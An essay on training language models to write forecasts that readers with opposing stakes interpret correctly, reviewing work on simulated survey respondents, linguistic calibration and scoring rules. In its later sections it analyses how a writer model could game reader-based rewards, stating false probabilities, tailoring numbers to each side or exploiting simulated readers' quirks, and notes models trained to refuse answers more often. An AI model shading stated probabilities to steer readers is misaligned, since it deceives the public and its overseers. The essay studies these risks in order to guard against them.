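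Simulated people are also too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to a large American survey and found that the personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. A simulated port supporter may read, believe and repeat only good news about the port, while a real one might also worry about its cost.

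In other ways, models' answers change too readily. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 British people for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. The simulated views changed more often than the participants' views did, but by smaller amounts, and the models mostly gave too many neutral answers. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested 12 models and found that they conformed to those around them more than people do.

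The study of Reddit comments also suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the models a person's actual starting view. With that information, five of the six models showed no clear bias in one direction, although their average error was still 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models failed when they had to infer the starting view from demographics and personality. A simulated port supporter should therefore start from a real supporter's stated probability, not from a description such as "a 58-year-old harbor worker". Research cited in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that such details explain only a small share of the differences in people's subjective judgments.

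A model's prior associations with a subject can also affect its answers. Yang included a neutral label, such as "exposure X", alongside the real ones to measure this effect. A developer could do the same by testing each draft once with the port's name and once with "project X".

These errors point in different directions, so no single correction will fix them. Simulated readers can still help find problems. They can read all 795 excerpts and flag those that seem furthest from 35%. People will check the flagged excerpts, so it does little harm if half turn out to be fine. Choi and colleagues similarly conclude that simulations are better for diagnosing differences from human judgment than for replacing it.

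Developers have to measure the motive gap, the gap in beliefs and the error after a delay with human readers. A simulated reader can only estimate what a person would forget in two weeks. Developers also have to confirm with people which of two formats is better before they rely on simulated readers to choose between other formats, or use simulated readers in training.

Comparing average gaps isn't enough for that check. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) also compares real and simulated partisans using Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. Suppose people and models both show a motive gap of 9 points, but the standard deviation is 20 for people's answers and only 5 for the models'. Cohen's d is then 0.45 for people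 and 1.8 for the models, so the two simulated groups overlap much less than the real ones.

### From paid volunteers to people with real stakes

A five-dollar payment gives someone a reason to hope that a port opened on time, but a resident who has campaigned for the port for years also has friends, a reputation and firm beliefs tied to it. The motive gap could well be larger among such residents. When Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions, the gap between farmers and bakers roughly halved too, although the sessions were too small to rule out chance.

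Investors also differ because misreading a forecast can cost them money. That should make them careful, but the fivefold accuracy bonus in the wheat experiment did not make participants more careful. Officials may know enough about a project to have good reasons to doubt the forecast, and they may skim a page that paid volunteers read closely.

Some evidence suggests that professionals also slant what they pass on. Thaler and colleagues' second experiment had academic researchers report the results of research papers to government policymakers. Researchers who could earn more by making an effect seem large were 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and the policymakers who heard from them gave estimates 22% higher. However, the experimenters still assigned the researchers' stakes, and the researchers had no history with the policies.

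The best follow-up would recruit people who already support or oppose a real port, ask for their own probabilities, and then randomly show them one of the two versions. Dieckmann and colleagues used existing views in this way to study gun and climate forecasts. Researchers running the follow-up couldn't tell how much of the motive gap came from wishes and how much from earlier beliefs, but they could fairly compare the size of the gap across the two versions because people would be assigned to them at random. If the numbered version narrowed the gap among paid volunteers but not among these residents, a developer would know that it fails with the people most likely to quote it at a hearing.

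## Training a model to write forecasts that resist selective reading

If researchers can measure how people read a forecast, developers can train a model to write forecasts that people read correctly. The closest published method does this for trivia questions. Extending it to readers with opposite stakes looks feasible, but a careless version would teach the model to state false probabilities. A fixed template may give much of the benefit without training.

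### Rewarding a text for what readers take from it

A language model that doesn't know an answer often gives a wrong one with complete confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to include its confidence in ordinary paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

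They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in four steps:

1. They turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic and sampled many paragraphs from the model for each request.
2. A second model summarised each set of paragraphs, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared.
3. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, so that it learned to write such a paragraph in one attempt.
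4. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes texts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write texts like the high-scoring ones. A simulated reader saw each paragraph and gave a probability to each possible answer to the trivia question.

The reward in the last step was essentially

R = log f(y),

where f(y) is the probability that the reader gave to the true answer y. If the reader gives it 90%, the model earns −0.11. For 60% it earns −0.51, and for 5% it earns −3.00. The log is a proper scoring rule, so the model gains nothing by making the reader too confident or too doubtful.

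The table compares the result with a version of Llama trained only to be factually correct. Calibration error is the average difference between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| | Trained for correctness | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, simulated readers | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Calibration error, simulated readers | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
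| Right answers, human readers | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Calibration error, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |

In the first column, the share of right answers and the calibration error add up to about 100%, which means readers were almost certain of everything they read. Any honest expression of doubt would have helped them, and step 3 accounts for more than 80% of the improvement among human readers. The reader-based reward in step 4 brought a smaller gain. A model trained only on simulated readers also worked for people, so developers may not need to pay human readers to take part in training.

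The reading task was easy, however, because many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers. That made sense for measuring what the text conveyed, but it removed the prior beliefs that distort how people read a forecast. Nobody in the study had a stake in the trivia either, so the results can't show whether the method works on motivated readers.

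### What later methods changed

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also used a simulated listener, but one that only accepted or rejected each answer. It trained the model using both whether each answer was right and whether the listener accepted it.

Most later work kept the proper scoring rule but left the reader out of training. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and rewarded scores that matched a fact-checker's verdict. They argue that confidence statements inside a text are easy for people to interpret but hard for software to process. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *ConfTuner* (2025) also apply proper scoring rules to a model's stated confidence, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does so for forecasts. In the forecasting paper, every model trained this way had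 a lower Brier score than the original model on 965 held-out questions. These methods improve the numbers that models state, but don't address how people read them.

Two projects from 2026 treat the confidence score and its wording as separate problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to report scores that matched how consistently they gave the same answer. Another model then rewrote the text to express those scores in words. The team kept the wording out of the reinforcement learning partly because such training tends to narrow a model's wording to a few phrases.

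*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a statement's meaning as the spread of probabilities that readers take from it, which comes close to measuring how much room it leaves for interpretation. Three small language models stand in for the readers. The system corrects the answering model's confidence, finds phrases with a similar spread in a prepared list, and rewrites the answer with them. A rewriting model that was given the corrected confidence but chose its own phrases conveyed that confidence less reliably.

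Their measure of error would work badly for disputed forecasts, though. It gave confident but wrong statements an average penalty of 2.93 when readers agreed on what they meant, and 0.49 when readers disagreed (although the statements they disagreed on also sounded less confident). This difference is reasonable in a measure of how surprised readers would be, but a model trained to minimize the penalty could lower it by choosing phrases that supporters and opponents read differently.

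In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play someone selling a house and penalized it for moving a trusting buyer's beliefs away from the facts. Their measure of deception fell from 0.49 for the ordinary chat version of the model to 0.11 for the trained one. The seller's task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, which is a bigger loss than the paper's "without significant sacrifice" suggests.

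None of these listeners wanted a particular answer to be true. Research on AI forecasting has also focused more on accuracy than on presentation. The survey by Xu and colleagues, for example, leaves out papers in which language models only write reports.

### Adding readers with opposite stakes

Nobody seems to have published a method that trains on readers with opposite motives, so the method described here is a proposal. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 35% chance that a port will open on time. A separate model, the writer, turns this forecast and its branches into a short text. Two simulated readers, one who gains if the port opens on time and one who gains if it doesn't, then report what they think the forecast is.

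Let p be the forecast, and r(for) and r(against) the two readings. A natural penalty is the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

½[(r(for) − p)² + (r(against) − p)²] = (r̄ − p)² + (M/2)²,

where r̄ is the average of the two readings and M is the motive gap between them. The first part is the error that both sides share, and the second grows with their disagreement. A writer that minimizes the average therefore has a reason to reduce both.

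The developer could instead penalize only the worse of the two errors. The choice can change which draft wins:

| Draft | Supporters read | Opponents read | Average squared error | Worse squared error | Motive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 35% | 50 | 100 | 10 points |
| B | 43% | 27% | 64 | 64 | 16 points |

Draft A has the lower average error, but draft B has the smaller worst error, even though B leaves the two sides further apart. For two groups with equal weight, the average seems the better measure. The worst error becomes more useful with many groups, since an average over ten kinds of reader can hide one kind that badly misreads the text.

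Band and colleagues scored their reader against the true answer. A developer could score readings of a port forecast the same way once the outcome is known, but scoring them against p gives a much clearer signal. Suppose one draft leads readers to 35% and another to 45%, and 35% is right. The second draft's Brier score is better by 0.12 if the port opens, and the first's is better by 0.08 if it doesn't. Scoring against the outcome therefore favors the wrong draft 35% of the time, and the first draft's average advantage is only 0.01. It would take about 90 ports for that advantage to equal one standard error. Scoring against p favors the right draft every time, and the developer can train the forecaster's accuracy separately.

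Getting realistic simulated readers is harder. Simulated partisans don't yet react to motives as people do, so the developer would have to fit them to human data. An experiment in which 2,000 people each read four forecasts produces 8,000 readings, but a comparison of two formats spreads them over only eight texts. Spreading them over 400 texts, with ten supporters and ten opponents reading each, would be better for training a simulated reader. The measured gap between supporters and opponents on any single text would be very noisy, with a standard error of about 9 points if readings have a standard deviation of 20, but the developer could still fit the simulated reader to the pattern across all 400.

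### An adversary that looks for excerpts

Both readers see the whole text, so the training described so far doesn't protect against partial quotation. A third model, the adversary, could search each draft for the excerpt e that would mislead people most. The writer would then receive a penalty of λ(r(e) − p)², where r(e) is the probability a fresh reader infers from that excerpt alone and λ is the weight given to the penalty.

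On its own, this penalty would teach the writer to leave out information. If the worst excerpt is again "our forecast will rise to 60%", the penalty is λ × 25² = 625λ, and the easiest way to avoid it is to delete the conditional forecast. Training therefore also has to include a question to readers about what the forecast would be if funding passes. A reader who never saw the 60% may answer 35%, which adds a penalty of 625a, where a is the weight on this question.

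The penalty is thus 625λ for keeping the sentence and 625a for deleting it, so the writer keeps it only if a is larger than λ. But the writer can also phrase the sentence so that the condition is hard to cut off, which is the behavior the training should encourage. If the worst excerpt then leads people to 45%, the penalty for keeping the information falls to 100λ, which is less than the penalty for deleting it as long as a is more than 0.16λ.

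The adversary should also have to choose a complete clause that someone might plausibly quote. Any text that mentions 10% contains the excerpt "10%", so if the adversary could choose that alone, the writer would learn to avoid numbers.

### When the best-scoring text is false

The main objection is that a reward based on readers' conclusions can favor a forecast that misstates the model's estimate. Suppose a reader adds 10 points to every number. If the model's estimate is 35% and it writes "35%", the reader concludes 45%. If it writes "25%", the reader concludes 35%, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.2375 to 0.2275. Training on this reward would therefore teach the model to write 25% when its estimate is 35%.

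Overstating the confidence of advice can help people answer more accurately. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), people answered two-way questions, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answers. The researchers modeled how people respond to advice and used that model to find the most helpful way to distort the confidence, which was to overstate it. New participants gave more accurate final answers when they saw the overstated confidence. In a follow-up with 100 people in Britain, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with undistorted confidence.

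The overstatement worked because participants tended to ignore advice that was better than their own judgment. On paintings, for instance, the advice was right 90% of the time, while unaided people were right 64% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use, but they also describe the distortion as a "nudge" that could help people absorb what a probability means.

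Such a nudge works much worse in a public forecast. Other readers may not add 10 points when they see "25%". Events that the model called 25% likely would happen 35% of the time, so its published record would look miscalibrated. And once people learn that the numbers are shaded, they will correct for it in different ways.

Shading also can't narrow the motive gap. Suppose supporters add 15 points to whatever they read and opponents subtract 5:

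| Text | Supporters read | Opponents read | Average squared error | Motive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 35% | 50% | 30% | 125 | 20 points |
| States 30% | 45% | 25% | 100 | 20 points |
| States 35%, in a clearer format | 40% | 33% | 14.5 | 7 points |

Changing the number moves both sides together, so it removes only the error they share. A useful improvement has to reduce the error they don't share, as the last row illustrates with invented data.

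A developer can answer this objection by not letting the writing model set the number. The forecaster decides on 35%, a program inserts it into the text, and training can change only the wording, order and format. Liu and colleagues' two-step method is the closest precedent, although it then turns the number into words. The forecaster and the writer should also be separate models, because training a forecasting model to please readers might damage its forecasts. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a risk of this kind in its title, and Bradley-Terry training is a common way of training models on pairwise preferences.

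Even when the number is fixed, the writer can slant a forecast through its wording. If readers tend to be too optimistic, "only a 35% chance" may score better than "a 35% chance". A simple check is to reverse the outcome and keep the number the same. If the writer says "only a 35% chance" of opening on time but "a 35% chance" of missing the deadline, its wording is slanted. The developer could also add a reader with no stake in the outcome and reject any text that this reader doesn't take to mean 35%, even if the text would bring the other two readers' average estimate closer to the forecast.

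### A different text for each reader

If supporters add 10 points to a forecast and opponents subtract 10, the system could tell supporters 25% and opponents 45%. Both would conclude 35%, and the motive gap would disappear. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that a system with perfect knowledge of how a person uses advice could correct exactly for that person's biases.

This would fail as soon as the two sides compared their answers. The system would have produced two forecasts 20 points apart, and each side could quote the one meant for the other. A supporter could even get the 45% without waiting for an opponent to share it, just by posing as an opponent. A biased reader given the honest 35% would at least have the right number to show others.

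Milder tailoring is easier to justify. Band and colleagues suggest fitting confidence statements to different groups of users, and Yeh and colleagues mention adapting their scoring to the audience. A dock worker and a bond investor may well need different explanations. But the probability, date and conditions should be identical in every version, and the public record should include all the versions. Otherwise one side will find a phrase in the other's version that suits it better.

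### Other ways the training could go wrong

A writer model will learn to exploit anything that works on its simulated readers, including habits that people don't share. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on arguments from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A writer trained on such readers might fill its forecasts with references to "212 sources" because such references persuade language models.

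Models may also overestimate how much rewording helps. In the first experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model replaced emotive words in news articles with milder ones. This had no detectable effect on conservative readers' trust in articles from the other side or their willingness to engage with them. More extensive rewriting worked better, but the models overestimated the effect of their own changes. A developer who relied on simulated readers could therefore see steady progress in training with no effect on real readers.

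Band and colleagues limited this problem by penalizing the writer for drifting too far from the version it had reached before reinforcement learning. In their notation, the penalty for a text z is

β log[π(RL)(z) / π(SFT)(z)],

where the two probabilities are how likely the new and the earlier version of the model are to write z. A text that the earlier model would almost never have written costs a lot, so the writer can't easily slip into strange phrases that only the simulated reader likes. A developer could also use readers built on several different models and keep one of them out of the training. If scores rise for the training readers but not for the one left out, the writer is probably exploiting quirks.

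Training can also make a model too cautious. The models in *LACIE* declined to answer more often after training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues present this as a benefit, which it can be when the alternative is a wrong answer. In Band and colleagues' test on biographies, 47% of their model's claims were correct, compared with 40% for the model trained for correctness. But they attribute part of the difference to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A forecast writer given a fixed number can't replace it with "the outcome is uncertain", but it can still obscure the number with qualifications.

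Readability is also likely to suffer, because a simulated reader doesn't get bored. A word limit and ratings from people who have to use the forecasts would help. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that careful wording doesn't have to be clumsy. In their human evaluations, the rewritten texts beat the strongest alternative 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

### Whether this is manipulation

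Some people will object to any system that analyzes how they misread things and then adjusts its text to change their conclusions, much as an advertiser does. Good intentions are no defense, since most people who slant a text believe they are right.

Every forecast has to put something first, and that choice affects readers even if the writer ignores it. I think the conclusion the training aims at matters most. The proposed reward depends only on what readers think the forecast is, not on whether they believe it, support the port or feel hopeful. Abdulhai and colleagues' penalty goes further, because it targets what the listener believes. That is fine when the facts about a house are known, but a forecast of 35% may be wrong, and people should stay free to reject it.

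Another useful test is whether the technique would still work if readers knew about it. Putting the overall probability first works just as well after the developer tells readers that it's there because people tend to pick out the 60%. Writing 25% so that readers will think 35% stops working once they know the reason. The developer should publish the reward, the instructions for the simulated readers and some rejected drafts, so that supporters and opponents can check that the training doesn't favor either side.

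### Templates and other simple options

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. A developer could write the key sentences once and let a program fill in the blanks:

> As of *date*, there is a *p*% chance that *event* will happen by *deadline*, and a (100 − *p*)% chance that it won't. There is a *w*% chance that *condition* will be met. Our forecast will be *p₁*% if we learn that it has been met and *p₂*% if we learn that it hasn't.

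The program can't skew the number or adapt it to the user, and it can check that the branches add up to the overall probability. People who see many such forecasts will learn which parts they contain, so they may notice when someone has removed one.

A template's biggest advantage over a trained model is that it is easier to test. Its sentences stay the same, so the developer can learn a lot about every later forecast that uses them from a single large experiment with people. A trained model writes new text each time, so an experiment covers only a sample of what it might write. A template is also easier to fix. If people in the experiment misquote "our forecast will be 60%", the developer can edit that one line.

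Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier method, which trained models on simple sentence templates, for producing unnatural and repetitive text. That is a drawback for a chatbot that has to express doubt about every sentence of a long answer. In a forecast, only the few sentences with probabilities need a fixed form, and repeating that form makes forecasts easier to compare.

The template doesn't cover the reasons for the forecast, which include some of the most quotable lines, such as "Planning is on schedule". A developer could ask an ordinary model for ten drafts of the reasons, have the adversary find the most misleading excerpt in each, and publish the draft whose excerpt misleads least. This method uses the same simulated readers as the full proposal but needs no training, and choosing among ten drafts exploits those readers' quirks less than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning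 would.

A model trained to write forecasts would be worth its cost only if it beat this combination in a test with people. If its advantage were only 2 or 3 points of motive gap, the developer would need thousands of participants to detect it.
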